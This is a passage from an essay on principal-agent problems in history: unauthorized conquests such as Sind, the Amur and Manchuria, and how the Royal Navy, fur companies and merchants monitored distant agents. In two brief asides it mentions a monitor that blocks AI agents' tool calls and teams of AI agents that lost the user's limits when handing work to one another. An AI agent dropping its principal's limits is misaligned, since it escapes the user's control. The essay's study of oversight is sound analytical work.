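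Telegraph stations were not randomly distributed either. Governments and companies presumably built them first where they had business, and ministers were more likely to have plans for those places too. Controlling for year and distance helps account for the network's spread outward from Europe and North America, but it doesn't fully account for how much the government already cared about a territory. The measure also leaves out the agent's location. Orenburg, for example, had a telegraph link to Saint Petersburg in the 1850s, but Cherniaev's front was another month's journey away.

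Unauthorized seizures took place an average of about 7,000 kilometers from the capital, compared with 5,500 for authorized ones. Once Anderson controlled for the telegraph and the other factors, distance had no measurable effect, as one would expect if distance matters mainly because it slows communication. But the estimate is imprecise and does not rule out an effect of around ten percentage points over 5,000 kilometers.

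Finally, the classification depends on written records. Anderson suspects that he has missed some unauthorized seizures, because leaders had reasons to conceal that they had lost control and some may have destroyed records. But if a minister hinted that he would welcome a conquest and avoided putting it in writing, his officer would appear from the archives to have disobeyed him.

Even taken at face value, the figures don't show that the telegraph was decisive. Ten unauthorized seizures happened in territories that had a telegraph station, and governments successfully ordered 75 acquisitions in territories without one.

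### Sind, 1843

The conquest of Sind, which Lord Ellenborough defended in his letter to Queen Victoria, shows how hard it can be to decide who disobeyed. *British relations with Sind, 1799-1843* (Huttenback, 1962) presents it as a notable case of the British Empire growing while the authorities at home opposed expansion. According to *British Annexation of Sind in 1843* (2008), historians divide into two main schools. One blames General Sir Charles Napier, a frustrated soldier who wanted glory and wealth. The other emphasizes Britain's search for a way to defend India.

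In 1842, after British defeats in Afghanistan, a British officer reported that two or three of the amirs who ruled Sind had become hostile. Ellenborough, the governor-general of India, replied that he would punish any ruler who had plotted against Britain and might even confiscate his lands. But he required clear proof, and that British agents had not provoked the hostility.

Beasley, who has studied Napier's motives, argues that Ellenborough already wanted to use Napier to take Sind, partly to cut off an opium trade route. Napier did not learn this for a long time. In October 1842 he told Ellenborough that he could not understand how any "sane man" could think of extending British territory beyond India's rivers, although he had begun to favor occupying the town of Sukkur. He later wrote, in a passage quoted by The Victorian Web, "We have no right to seize Sind, yet we shall do so". He provoked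 the amirs into fighting and had defeated them by March 1843.

If Beasley is right, Napier did roughly what his immediate superior wanted, and the main breach of authority was Ellenborough's. Anderson counts the conquest as unauthorized either way, because he considers only leaders in the capital. The difference matters to a company's directors, because replacing Napier would have left Ellenborough, who wanted the territory, in office.

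The East India Company's directors didn't discourage the next general either. The Victorian Web reports that they were shocked by Napier's actions in Sind but awarded him £60,000 in silver rupees for taking it.

### The Amur, 1850

In August 1850, Gennadii Nevelskoi took the Amur Basin for Russia with little more than a declaration, whereas Napier had needed an army and two battles. A reply from Nevelskoi's government would have taken months to reach him. China also claimed the region and did not cede the land north of the river until a treaty in 1858.

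Czar Nicholas I accepted the annexation. "Where once the Russian flag has been raised," he said, "never shall it be lowered." *Inadvertent Expansion* uses the remark to illustrate national honor. Taken literally, it would let any officer commit the empire to keeping a territory by raising the flag there, however little the land was worth. By the summer of 1852, Russian agents had also taken the neighboring Ussuri region without authorization. The czar's response to the first seizure may have encouraged the second, but the dates alone can't prove it.

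Russia did not follow the rule consistently. In 1871, General Konstantin von Kaufman occupied the Ili region of western China without authority. Russian leaders again worried about honor, and some people in the capital wanted to keep the territory. But after nearly ten years they returned it because they feared a war with China. In the 1850s, China could do little about the Amur because it was fighting a huge civil war.

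### Manchuria, 1931 to 1932

Before Japan conquered Manchuria, the cabinet in Tokyo had several warnings of the plot and could send orders by telegraph, so slow communication can't explain the conquest.

The Kwantung Army, a force of 10,400, guarded Japan's railway and leased territory in northeastern China. Its staff officers, especially Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji and his colleague Itagaki Seishiro, began planning an invasion in July 1929. They wanted Manchuria's resources for a future war with the West. The planning took more than two years, longer than each commanding general served. In May 1931 Ishiwara wrote that the army could create an occasion for war "with a plot and force the nation to go along".

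Rumors reached Tokyo by August. On September 11 Emperor Hirohito questioned the war minister about army discipline, and on September 15 the Japanese consul general in Mukden telegraphed that the army was gathering troops and ammunition. The War Ministry sent General Tatekawa to stop any plot, but an accomplice at army headquarters cabled ahead, "Plot discovered. Tatekawa coming." The telegraph thus helped the conspirators act faster as well as the government, and they moved the attack up from September 27 to September 18, the day Tatekawa arrived. Itagaki had him taken to a restaurant, where he drank until he passed out.

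At 10:20 that night, a Kwantung Army lieutenant set off an explosion on the Japanese railway so that the army could blame Chinese troops. Prime Minister Wakatsuki Reijiro's cabinet met at eight the next morning and decided to contain the fighting. The army held Mukden by that afternoon, and the war minister passed on the cabinet's order that evening. On September 23 the cabinet forbade an advance into northern Manchuria, but the army went in that November.

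The cabinet could communicate with the army but had little power over it. Under the constitution, the army answered to the emperor, and field officers claimed the right to plan and conduct operations without civilian interference. The army or navy minister could bring down a cabinet by resigning. The government also depended on the Kwantung Army for information, because its consulates had few staff and often relied on army sources.

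The cabinet at first feared the Soviet Union would intervene or other powers would impose sanctions. But local Chinese forces had orders not to resist, the Soviet Union stayed out, and the Western powers did little. Each easy victory made the cautious ministers look mistaken and gave the press more to celebrate. Wakatsuki's government fell in December. In the February election, his party lost 127 seats and its majority to rivals who had called its China policy weak.

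His successor, Inukai Tsuyoshi, took a harder line on Manchuria but was alarmed by how it had been won. On February 15, 1932, he wrote to a senior army official that field officers had made their superiors go along. He feared that officers might make a custom of causing disturbances, believing that their superiors would finally give "ex post facto approval to all matters". Two weeks later Japan proclaimed the puppet state of Manchukuo. In May young officers murdered Inukai, partly because he wanted stricter civilian control of the military. Ishiwara received a medal and an early promotion, and Itagaki later became war minister.

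*Inadvertent Expansion* attributes the cabinet's acceptance of the conquest of Manchuria mainly to falling geopolitical risk. Tokyo's resistance did weaken as the expected retaliation didn't come, but ministers also had reason to fear their own army officers, who had planned two coups in 1931. The second included plans to assassinate Wakatsuki and his foreign minister. The case can't show whether the cabinet would have accepted the conquest if it had feared only foreign powers.

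A more recent case might follow the same pattern. In April 2014 Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, crossed into eastern Ukraine with 52 volunteers and helped start the war there. The historian Mark Galeotti believes that he acted without orders and apparently against them. *Inadvertent Expansion* notes that Moscow seemed reluctant to get involved at first but sent about 6,500 troops that August. Much less evidence is available about these decisions than about those in Tokyo, and a government that wanted to deny responsibility would also have tried to look reluctant.

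### Fiume, where Italy refused

After the First World War, Italy wanted the Adriatic port of Fiume, now Rijeka in Croatia, but hoped to get it through negotiation. On September 11, 1919, the poet and war veteran Gabriele D'Annunzio set out with 186 Italian soldiers to take it. Troops with orders to stop him cheered and joined him. He reached the city the next day with at least 2,000 men, took it without anyone being killed, and announced its annexation.

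Prime Minister Francesco Nitti refused to accept D'Annunzio's seizure of Fiume and ordered a blockade. American, British and French troops had been occupying Fiume alongside the Italians, and President Woodrow Wilson insisted that it become a free city. Italy owed its allies $3.5 billion and still needed American credit. But Nitti also feared a public backlash, and he softened the blockade after a few days. In November 1920 his successor, Giovanni Giolitti, signed a treaty with Yugoslavia that made Fiume independent. D'Annunzio still wouldn't leave, so Giolitti sent in the army and navy on Christmas Eve, when few people would be reading newspapers. An Italian warship shelled D'Annunzio's palace on December 26, and he left two days later.

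Anderson pairs Fiume with Manchuria to show the effect of risk. In both cases, the government could communicate quickly but had weak control of its army, and the conquest was popular. Wilson's firmness and Italy's debts are one plausible reason for the different outcomes, but there are others. Two months after the seizure, Italian voters kept Nitti in office and gave the nationalists only a handful of seats, whereas Japanese voters punished the party that had tried to restrain the army. Italy also had much less to give up, since Fiume covered about 30 square kilometers and Manchuria nearly a million.

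Two French seizures of Tonkin, in what is now northern Vietnam, are a closer comparison. The French government returned the territory in 1874 because it feared how Germany and Britain would react. After another unauthorized conquest in 1882–83, it kept the territory because it expected little trouble, but a war with China followed. The two cases support the idea that leaders respond to risk as they perceive it. They fit less well with Anderson's definition of risk as an objective condition, which assumes that leaders usually judge risk correctly.

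Governments also refused territory for reasons unrelated to risk. Britain gave up the Transkei region of South Africa in 1835 partly because it seemed worthless and partly because the treatment of its inhabitants had revolted the public. President Grover Cleveland turned down Hawaii in 1893 because he had no interest in it.

Refusing territory that an agent had seized didn't necessarily deter the next agent. D'Annunzio had declared war on his own country, but the government considered him too popular to punish, and he later lived beside Lake Garda at its expense. A captain who expects to keep his pension even if his company's directors disown him has reason to try to seize a harbor, even one they will probably give back.

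## Monitoring an agent who is far away

Faster messages help a principal only if someone other than the agent writes some of them, as the Japanese cabinet found in Manchuria. *Inadvertent Expansion* concludes that monitoring across the distances of the nineteenth-century empires took so many resources that it was effectively impossible. That is fair for close supervision, but merchants and navies with equally slow mail found methods that took fewer resources, and some of them seem to have worked.

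### Four ways to monitor

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, disputed the view that the US Congress neglects its duty to oversee government agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In a "fire alarm", it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and examines only the work that somebody has complained about. They argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because the people affected look for problems on its behalf.

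A principal who actively monitors an agent can watch what he does, check his results, or audit his records afterwards. Distance affects each method differently.

Watching a captain's conduct requires an observer on the spot, because the captain's own account is no substitute for observation. To prevent a forbidden landing, the observer must either get an answer from the directors before the boats reach the beach or have the authority to stop the captain. The monitor that Xu and colleagues placed in front of AI agents' tool calls could block a call before it took effect, but an inspector eight months from head office has to decide alone. That makes him another agent, with his own bias and the chance to collude with the captain.

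Checking an agent's results takes much less communication than supervising his work, because owners can count a cargo whenever it arrives. But results also depend on luck. Silverman and Ingram, in *Managing Agency Problems in Early Shareholder Capitalism*, studied transatlantic ships between 1744 and 1785. When a ship sank, was captured by privateers or arrived too late to sell its cargo at a good price, the owners could rarely tell whether the captain was to blame. Suppose one captain in five is careless, and careless captains lose their ships on 10 percent of voyages while careful ones lose theirs on 5 percent. In 1,000 voyages, careless captains lose 20 ships and careful captains lose 40, so owners who dismiss every captain who loses a ship will dismiss two careful captains for each careless one.

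A ship's owners can give the captain a share in it, so that he loses money when they do. But they still depend on his account of what happened, and he still cares more about his own life than they do.

Auditing works even when mail is slow, because a ledger for June is as good evidence in February as it was in July. But an audit finds fraud only after it has happened, and the agent keeps his gains in the meantime. If a fraud earns a governor 100 a month and the order to stop takes eight months to arrive, he makes 800 before it reaches him. If the auditors have an even chance of catching him, the penalty has to exceed 1,600 to deter him. A governor who keeps all the books himself can also make them agree, so the auditors need goods they can count or a second record kept by someone with different interests.

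The principal needs a way to receive complaints that does not pass through the agent. A governor who collects and forwards complaints can hold back the ones about himself, so a lack of complaints may mean that all is well or that nobody can get a letter out. The people harmed must also know what the principal has forbidden and have some hope of a hearing. In the dispute over Spain's New Laws, the settlers had a way to complain without going through the agent, and the Indians mostly did not.

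Complainants can mislead too, since a rival merchant who reports the captain may want the harbor for himself. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a long disagreement about how much oversight can achieve. Some scholars assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so delegating amounts to abdicating. Others see how much oversight is available to legislators and assume that it is enough. Institutions that had to control people across an ocean offer some evidence on who is right.

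### The Hudson's Bay Company

Charles II chartered the Hudson's Bay Company in May 1670. According to the University of Oxford's *Case Study #10*, the charter gave the company exclusive rights to trade in and colonize the area that drains into Hudson Bay. Its directors stayed in London, while managers bought furs at posts along the coast. Ice closed the bay for much of the year, so the answer to a letter sent with the supply ship usually arrived the following summer.

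*Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (Carlos and Nicholas, 1990) argues that the company understood the risk of opportunism among its managers and used employment contracts, control systems and a social structure suited to its aims to reduce it. Earlier historians had argued that delays like this left chartered companies unable to control their managers.

A contract set an employee's terms before he sailed, so it did not depend on a quick reply. *Covenant Servants*, a history of the company's early contracts, describes them as economic, social and even moral agreements. Service on the bay also gave employees the chance to trap or trade privately. Sometimes an employee split the proceeds with the company, and sometimes with the captain of the supply ship. Sharing with the company gave him a reason to declare his furs, because he could openly keep part of their value. If he shared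 with the captain without the company's permission, he was colluding with the man best placed to report him.

The records worked as an audit because managers sent their journals and accounts to London, where the directors could compare them with the furs that came off the ship. *Transaction cost economics and nineteenth century fur trade accounting* (1996) followed up this part of the argument with original documents from 1821 to 1860, when great distances still slowed communication. As for the social controls, men who spent the winter together at a small post could see much that a committee in London could not, but whether they reported it depended on their loyalties.

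Geography also made private trade easier to detect. Furs were worth little until they reached a distant market, and they usually left the bay on company ships, so the directors could focus their searches there. Dutch officials in Asia, by contrast, could sell private cargo in dozens of ports without sending it anywhere near Amsterdam.

In *Managing the Manager*, Carlos and Nicholas (1993) modeled the company's problem and fitted the model to its records. They estimated that its managers could have caused serious trouble but that the company had them under control. Most historical claims about monitoring have no such estimate behind them. But the estimate depends on the model, and any furs a manager hid from the company would also be missing from its records.

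### The Royal Navy

The Hudson's Bay Company wanted to keep its managers from stealing, but the British Admiralty had to get its captains to fight, which was harder to check from London. *The British Navy Rules* (2002), by the economist Douglas Allen, explains how the Admiralty did this. Panickssery summarizes Allen's account in *Explaining British Naval Dominance During the Age of Sail*.

British captains earned prize money, a share of the value of what they captured, which could make a man rich for life. This rewarded them for chasing merchant ships, which carried valuable cargo and few guns. Fighting a warship was less profitable and more dangerous, and the captain stood in plain view on a raised deck, as Admiral Nelson did when a French sniper killed him at Trafalgar. A captain who preferred to avoid a fight could blame the weather, and the Admiralty could seldom prove otherwise. Even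 a commander who wanted to fight could take months to find the enemy. In 1805 Nelson spent almost eight months looking for the French and Spanish fleet and crossed the Atlantic twice.

Allen argues that the Navy's rules made up for this. The Navy kept more officers than it had ships for and put the rest ashore on half pay, so a captain who lost his command lost a great deal. The lieutenants and the master, the senior non-commissioned officer, had to keep detailed logs of what the ship did. The captain could not remove them, so the Admiralty had two sets of records of his conduct from men whose jobs did not depend on him.

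Two tactical rules helped with monitoring captains during battle. Ships fought in a line, usually with the admiral near the middle, where he could see who hung back. British captains also tried to stay upwind of the enemy. Square-rigged ships could not easily sail into the wind, so a captain who started upwind had almost nowhere to go except toward the enemy. The French deliberately chose the downwind side, from which a ship could leave. Staying upwind had a real drawback, because the ship leaned toward its opponent and its lower gunports could end up under water.

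In the wars of 1793 to 1815, the British had one ship captured or destroyed for every five their opponents lost. Among the largest warships, the ratio was one to thirty. Allen cites evidence that neither better ships nor better guns explain the difference.

A post on the blog Crooked Timber, *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, called the theory a just-so story that fits the facts because its author built it to fit them. Allen replied that the paper tests the theory by explaining things it was not built around. For example, privateers, which were privately owned ships that sailed to take prizes, had no such rules and didn't need them, because prize money already rewarded what their owners wanted. The Navy also refused to sell commissions, although the Army sold them. These comparisons support his case, but they don't separate the effect of the rules from that of Britain's other advantages. Years of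 blockade duty gave British crews far more practice at sea, and the Revolution drove many experienced officers out of the French navy.

The Navy also audited conduct after the event. *Nelson and the Court-Martial Tradition* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1929) describes a habit of holding courts-martial after important battles. After a defeat, an admiral stood trial. After a victory, one or more captains had to explain themselves, often over faults that look trivial now. Trying captains even after a victory makes sense if results depend heavily on luck, because a captain who hung back in a battle that others won has done the same thing as one who hung back in a defeat. But such trials also punish harmless departures from the rules, and Nelson ended the habit.

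The most famous trial was Admiral John Byng's. In 1756 he sailed to relieve the British garrison on Minorca, fought the French without a clear result, and withdrew. The island then fell. Even the facts of the withdrawal are uncertain in the literature on incentives. Panickssery notes that Allen says Byng sailed home instead of repairing his ships locally, whereas in another account he went to Gibraltar, where his replacement found him.

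HistoryNet reports that four admirals and nine captains tried Admiral John Byng under the twelfth Article of War, which covered officers who failed to do their utmost through cowardice, negligence or disaffection. A revision eleven years earlier had made death the only penalty. The court convicted him, the king refused clemency, and a firing squad shot him in March 1757.

Voltaire joked that the English shot an admiral now and then to encourage the others. *Encouraging Others*, a study by the economists Voth and Xu, tested whether this worked. They found that officers related to Admiral Byng fought markedly better after his execution. Across 963 courts-martial, captains also fought markedly better after a relative was convicted. But officers who still had other powerful connections improved little. The threat of death was the same for all, so the effect came mainly from losing a protector.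 D'Annunzio's popularity protected him in a similar way.

A severe punishment can deter captains even if news of it takes months to reach the fleet. But a rule that punishes only caution also encourages rashness. The Admiralty could accept that because its captains tended to be cautious. The same rule would have been disastrous if applied to rash officers like Cherniaev.

### When rewards follow what can be counted

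A reward for a measurable task, such as prize money, can draw effort away from other work, because an agent who spends time on that work gives up a chance to earn the reward. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in 1991.

Suppose the Admiralty wants a captain both to take prizes and to protect merchant convoys. It can count prizes. It can't count attacks that never happened, because a convoy may have arrived safely without meeting an enemy. The value of each task is the square root of the months he spends on it, so the first months matter most. On a flat salary he is willing to work ten months and has no reason to favor either task, so he divides them equally, as ordered:

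√5 + √5 = 4.47

A bonus for prizes persuades him to work twelve months, but he now spends all of them hunting merchant ships:

√12 + √0 = 3.46

He works a fifth more, but the Admiralty gets about 23 percent less from his work. The months he spends on prizes have more than doubled, so a report that covered only prizes would show a great success. The daily reports before My Lai had the same flaw.

A principal can weaken the reward, give the two tasks to different people, or require by rule the task the reward doesn't count and audit whether the agent does it. The Navy mostly relied on a rule, keeping prize money but making it a capital offense to avoid a fight.

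A principal can sometimes do better by measuring less. Allen's *The Lesser of Two Weevils* studies the board that supplied the Navy's food from 1683 to 1832, which had a reputation for corruption and incompetence. The board held excessive stocks, kept minimal accounts, had people watch each other, and punished offenders harshly. Allen argues that these practices were clever second-best answers to the high cost of measurement. He may be right, but an economist who expects to find efficiency can explain almost any odd practice this way.

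### The Maghribi traders' boycott

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They had no head office to discipline agents, as the Admiralty could by trying a captain or the Hudson's Bay Company by dismissing a manager. A merchant in Egypt would send goods to an agent in Sicily or Tunisia, who could steal them, neglect them, or lie about the price they fetched. Much of what historians know about this trade comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of old papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. The synagogue's members deposited documents there in case they contained the name of God.

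Greif (1989) argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* that these merchants formed a "coalition" held together by reputation. An agent who cheated one of them would lose the business of the rest. The difficulty is explaining why a merchant who had lost nothing would join the boycott, especially if the agent was skilled and charged little.

Greif answered with a model in 1993, whose reasoning a simplified version can show. Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 100, after which nobody will hire him again. To keep him honest, a merchant pays him a yearly premium *p* above what he could earn in other work. Let *s* be the weight the agent gives next year's premium compared with this year's, allowing for both his impatience and the chance that he will still have a job. The premiums are then worth *p*(1 + *s* + *s*² + …) = *p*/(1 − *s*), and honesty pays if:

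*p* ≥ 100(1 − *s*)

An agent with a good reputation who loses one employer soon finds another, so *s* depends only on how much he discounts the future. If he discounts it by a tenth each year, *s* is 0.9 and a premium of 10 keeps him honest. A known cheat has only his present job. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that it will end for reasons beyond his control, *s* falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the merchant must pay him a premium of 28. Merchants therefore avoid the cheat to save money, even if they aren't angry with him and don't believe he is dishonest by nature.

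The boycott depends on what merchants expect of each other. If they all expected others to overlook past cheating, a cheat would have the same prospects as any other agent, and merchants he hadn't cheated would have no reason to avoid him.

This system works well even when communication is slow. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, notes that not every merchant has to hear of every offense, as long as each can find out about an agent, and has a reason to, before hiring him. The agent also can't control the reports, because merchants and other agents in the same port write their own letters.

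In the published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie wrote that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They argued that the traders used courts to enforce agency agreements, and that only some of them formed a network of trusted associates that helped with informal enforcement.

Much of the dispute is over a handful of letters. One concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Edwards and Ogilvie held that his accusers had taken the matter to a court of law, so the damage to his reputation only supplemented a legal case. Greif replied that the word they read as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean almost any place where people gathered. Abūn complained in the letter that his correspondent was ashamed to receive his mail, and in another that nobody would become his partner.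 The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom both sides cite, found that he eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. If so, the boycott continued to hurt him after his peers had accepted his innocence.

In another case, a trader named Khallūf ben Mūsā sold a partner's pepper at a low price and later sold his own for more. This was luck, but a distant partner could have mistaken it for fraud. Khallūf had no legal duty to share the difference, but he did. There are two plausible explanations. Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation, while Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted an easy end to an unsatisfactory partnership.

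A third case involves both law and reputation. Ya‘qūb, a merchant in Fustat, appealed to a court several times about Yaḥyā, his agent in Tunisia, without effect. He then threatened to publicize Yaḥyā's conduct to Jewish communities "in east and west". Yaḥyā reported that people had turned hostile and that those who owed him money were withholding it. The court failed to make Yaḥyā pay, but it may have helped spread the accusation, a role Greif also gives it.

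In his earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), Greif objects that Edwards and Ogilvie rely on legal actions unrelated to trade. In 2012 he counted only four legal disputes over agency in all the secondary works they cite, every one in a Jewish court. But a low count of lawsuits doesn't prove that courts were unimportant, because a credible threat to sue can keep people out of court. A credible threat of a boycott can likewise make boycotts rare. Greif's five examples are too few to show how often merchants joined boycotts, or whether the whole community took part or only the smaller network that Edwards and Ogilvie accept. The letters support the claim that reputation mattered beyond the two people in a dispute, but they are weaker evidence that it mattered more than the law.

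### The English East India Company and its disobedient captains

The Navy, the fur company and the Maghribi merchants all treated unauthorized conduct as a loss. The English East India Company is the best-known counterexample. In *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, Erikson and Bearman (2006) reconstructed 4,572 voyages by the company's traders between 1601 and 1833 from ships' logs, journals, letters and ledgers, and mapped the links between ports season by season.

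The East India Company's directors wanted ships to go to Asia, load and return. Many captains instead stayed and sailed from port to port, using the company's ships to trade on their own account. Columbia Magazine quotes Erikson as dating this private trade to 1620 at the latest, and reports that the company formally censured and sometimes punished it. In practice, the company tolerated a great deal of it. According to Choi's *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858*, historians still disagree about how seriously the company enforced its rules even in its last decades.

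A captain trading for himself had a strong reason to find out which goods sold where, and he bore part of the loss if he guessed wrong. His detours connected ports the directors had never planned to connect. Erikson and Bearman conclude that the captains' misconduct unintentionally created an integrated trade network, and that the company in the long run benefited from its weak control. Erikson told Scientific American, in *Rogue Captains Built First Global Market*, that the company ended up with a larger network and more goods, and responded better to changes in Eastern markets.

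An audit of any single voyage would have missed this benefit. The auditor would have seen that the ship came home late with the captain's goods in the hold and correctly concluded that the captain had cheated, but no ledger recorded what the company learned about Asian markets. Strict monitoring enforces the principal's current plan, so it is most useful when that plan is good and least useful when the agents know much more than the principal about what would be better.

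The maps show which ports the captains connected, but not what the company would have earned if they had obeyed. It might have found the same routes through licensed exploration, without paying for the delays. Reason (2006) contrasts the English company with the Dutch one, which chose closer control and ran a centralized network from Java. This is only one comparison between companies that differed in many other ways, and Dutch officials also did plenty of private trade. The English captains were also merchants looking for profit, and their interests overlapped with the company's. If a captain started a war on his own account, the company would have to pay for it, even if he also made discoveries.

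### Cheaper messages and better information

The English captains had discretion because they knew the markets and London was too far away to ask. New technology can change either of these conditions, with opposite effects on that discretion. Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied these effects in modern companies in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014).

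Their theory treats a company as a way of solving problems. A local manager learns to handle the common ones and refers the rare ones upward. Suppose a certain kind of problem arises *f* times a year, learning to handle it takes *c* hours a year, and referring it takes *h* hours each time. He should learn to handle it himself if:

*f* > *c*/*h*

If an agent needs twelve hours to learn to handle a type of problem and one hour to refer a case to headquarters, he should learn to handle every type that comes up more than twelve times a year. Email that cuts a referral to fifteen minutes raises the threshold to forty-eight, so he sends more decisions to headquarters. A database that instead cuts learning to three hours lowers the threshold to three, so he decides more himself. If both times fall by the same proportion, the threshold stays the same. Whether computers centralize decisions therefore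 depends on which time they reduce proportionally more.

Bloom and colleagues tested this on American and European manufacturing firms. One of their measures of autonomy was how much a plant manager could invest without approval from headquarters. Plant managers had more autonomy in plants with enterprise resource planning, software that gives them detailed, current information about production, stocks and sales. Production workers had more autonomy in plants with computer-aided design and manufacturing. Intranets, which make it easier to ask questions and give orders, were associated with less autonomy for both groups.

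Firms choose their own technology, so a firm that already trusted its plant managers might have bought them better software. The researchers therefore used differences that individual firms had not chosen, such as their distance from where the planning software originated and the effect of regulation on telecommunications prices. The results became stronger. This approach helps only if distance and telecommunications prices had no effect on how firms were organized except through technology, which is hard to verify.

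In these terms, the telegraph was mainly a communication technology, and a good map of the coast was information for the captain. The theory leaves out distrust, however, because it assumes that the manager wants what headquarters wants and refers a problem only when he can't solve it. Planning software also lets headquarters see the plant's figures without asking the manager, so the firms that used it may have given managers more freedom partly because they could check on them more easily. The survey can't separate these explanations. The difference matters for a biased governor, because a better map would improve his knowledge of the harbor but not the directors' knowledge of him.

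## Choosing and training agents who will judge alike

A principal who can't watch a distant agent can try to send someone whose decisions don't need watching. If the governor used a better map of the harbor exactly as the directors would, the map would serve them as well as him.

A decision depends on what the principal wants, what she knows, and how she reasons. The argument for choosing or training an agent who shares her aims and way of reasoning is that he should choose what she would have chosen in his place, and he has the local facts in front of him. If so, she doesn't need to write instructions for every situation in advance, and checking his decisions afterwards would only confirm them.

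For this to work, the principal has to recognize or train an agent who judges as she does, and the resemblance has to last as long as the posting. The agent also needs information that she has and he can't see, such as the loan that falls due in the autumn. Judging alike doesn't give him this information, and teams of AI agents that all ran on one model still lost the user's limits when they handed work to one another. Finally, the principal's own judgment has to be worth copying.

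An agent's aims are also separate from his understanding. In *The Forest Ranger*, a study of officials in the US Forest Service, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman (1960) distinguished the will to carry out the leaders' decisions from the capacity to do so. A captain who shares the directors' wish to avoid war may still start one if he can't tell merchant ships from a squadron, and one who does read the coast perfectly may use that skill to take the harbor for himself.

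### Whether to choose the closest ally

Political scientists use the term "ally principle" for the rule that a principal delegates to the candidate whose preferences are closest to her own. According to *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010), the standard models support this rule if the candidates are otherwise equal. It can fail if candidates differ in ability or don't know exactly what their actions will bring about.

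The garrison example shows why. Suppose a governor makes mistakes, and they are as likely to give the harbor too many soldiers as too few. If *b* is his bias and *e* is the typical size of his mistakes, the directors' average loss is:

*b*² + *e*²

One candidate wants 50 soldiers too many and is typically wrong by 150. Another wants 100 too many but is typically wrong by only 50. With soldiers counted in thousands, the directors' loss is 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025 if they appoint the first man and 0.0100 + 0.0025 = 0.0125 if they appoint the second. They would lose twice as much with the first man, even though his aims are closer to theirs.

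Jo shows that the rule can fail even when the agent is perfectly informed, if the agent has a subordinate. In this model the subordinate acts first, and overruling him takes his boss time and effort. Suppose the captain wants 200 more soldiers than the directors do, and the governor will accept a garrison up to 80 men larger or smaller than he prefers rather than overrule the captain. If the governor wants exactly what the directors want, the captain stations 80 men too many and the governor lets it pass. If the governor would prefer 80 too few, the captain can go only 80 above that, so he stations the right number. The directors therefore do best with a governor who leans slightly the opposite way from the captain, provided they know how far the captain leans and how much the governor will tolerate.

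Evidence on whether legislatures follow the ally principle is mixed, partly because researchers have no good measure of what an agency wants. As Jo explains, they usually test instead whether legislators delegate less when the other party controls the executive. A study of major acts of Congress after the Second World War found that they do, but a study of state welfare programs from 1935 to 1996 found no such pattern. Neither result shows whether legislators benefited from delegating to allies.

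### Governors and their patrons

In *The Costs of Patronage*, the economist Guo Xu (2018) studied results directly, using personnel and tax records for 456 governors and 70 colonies of the British Empire between 1854 and 1966. The data exclude India, which had its own ministry. The governors answered to the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a minister in London. Until 1930 he could appoint whomever he liked, a system known as patronage. In a working paper with the same title, Xu (2017) quotes a historian who wrote that distance "required a policy of trust", because ministers could judge a governor only on information that the governor himself supplied.

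Xu counted a governor and a minister as connected if they were within sixteen steps of each other in a family tree, both held hereditary titles, had both gone to Eton, or had both gone to Oxford or Cambridge. Governors served six-year terms, but ministers lasted about three years on average, so a change of minister could give a governor a connection, or take one away, while he stayed in the same post. About a fifth of the governors gained or lost a connection during their careers, and Xu compared each man's record with and without one. This rules out the possibility that the connected governors were simply different kinds of people from the rest.

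During the patronage period, a governor earned about 10 percent more when he was connected to the minister than when he was not. Salaries depended on the colony, so the increase came from moves to better-paid posts, which were in larger colonies closer to London. But in the same colony, a governor raised about 4 percent less revenue a year when he was connected. He granted more exemptions from trade taxes, collected less in customs and invested less. Both gaps disappeared after a 1930 reform placed appointments under an independent board.

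In theory, connections could have raised or lowered revenue. In Xu's model, a governor chooses how hard to work according to:

effort = *θβV*

Here *θ* is his ability, *β* is the weight he gives to his future career, and *V* is how much an extra pound of revenue improves his prospects. A connection would raise *V* if the governor's career depended on his patron's success. Xu acknowledges in *The costs of public sector patronage*, a summary of the research in Microeconomic Insights, that this kind of loyalty could justify patronage. But *V* falls if a minister will promote his friend regardless of revenue, and halving *V* halves the governor's effort. The fall in revenue suggests that governors with a friend in London needed good results less.

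Ministers may also have chosen less able men. In the working paper, Xu used the six-year rotation to predict which colonies would receive connected governors. He estimated that each additional year under a connected governor reduced revenue growth over the governor's term by 13 percentage points, and he attributed this partly to poorer selection.

This tests the ally principle only indirectly, because two men can share a school and disagree about policy. Some ministers may even have wanted the tax exemptions, which went mostly to the settler elite, so part of the lost revenue could reflect shared aims. But governors with a connection also had more reported unrest and were less likely to receive public honors, which suggests that the government in London did not consider them successful.

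After 1930, governors and ministers still came from the same families and schools, but governors connected to the minister no longer did measurably worse than the others. A shared background apparently did little harm once a minister could no longer appoint his friends at will, but it brought no visible benefit either. The Depression, a world war and the approach of independence also changed the colonies in those years, so the reform may not explain the whole difference.

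### How the Forest Service trained its rangers

The Forest Service tried to produce agents who had more in common than the school they attended. In the 1950s its district rangers managed large areas of public land, far from their superiors and in daily contact with firms that wanted to use the forests. Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector* describes the danger that rangers would adopt local interests as their own. Kaufman studied five rangers in different parts of the country to find out why the Service nevertheless held together.

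Some of the methods he found were forms of monitoring. Rangers worked from a detailed manual, kept official diaries and filed regular reports. Inspectors visited them, and the public could appeal against their decisions.

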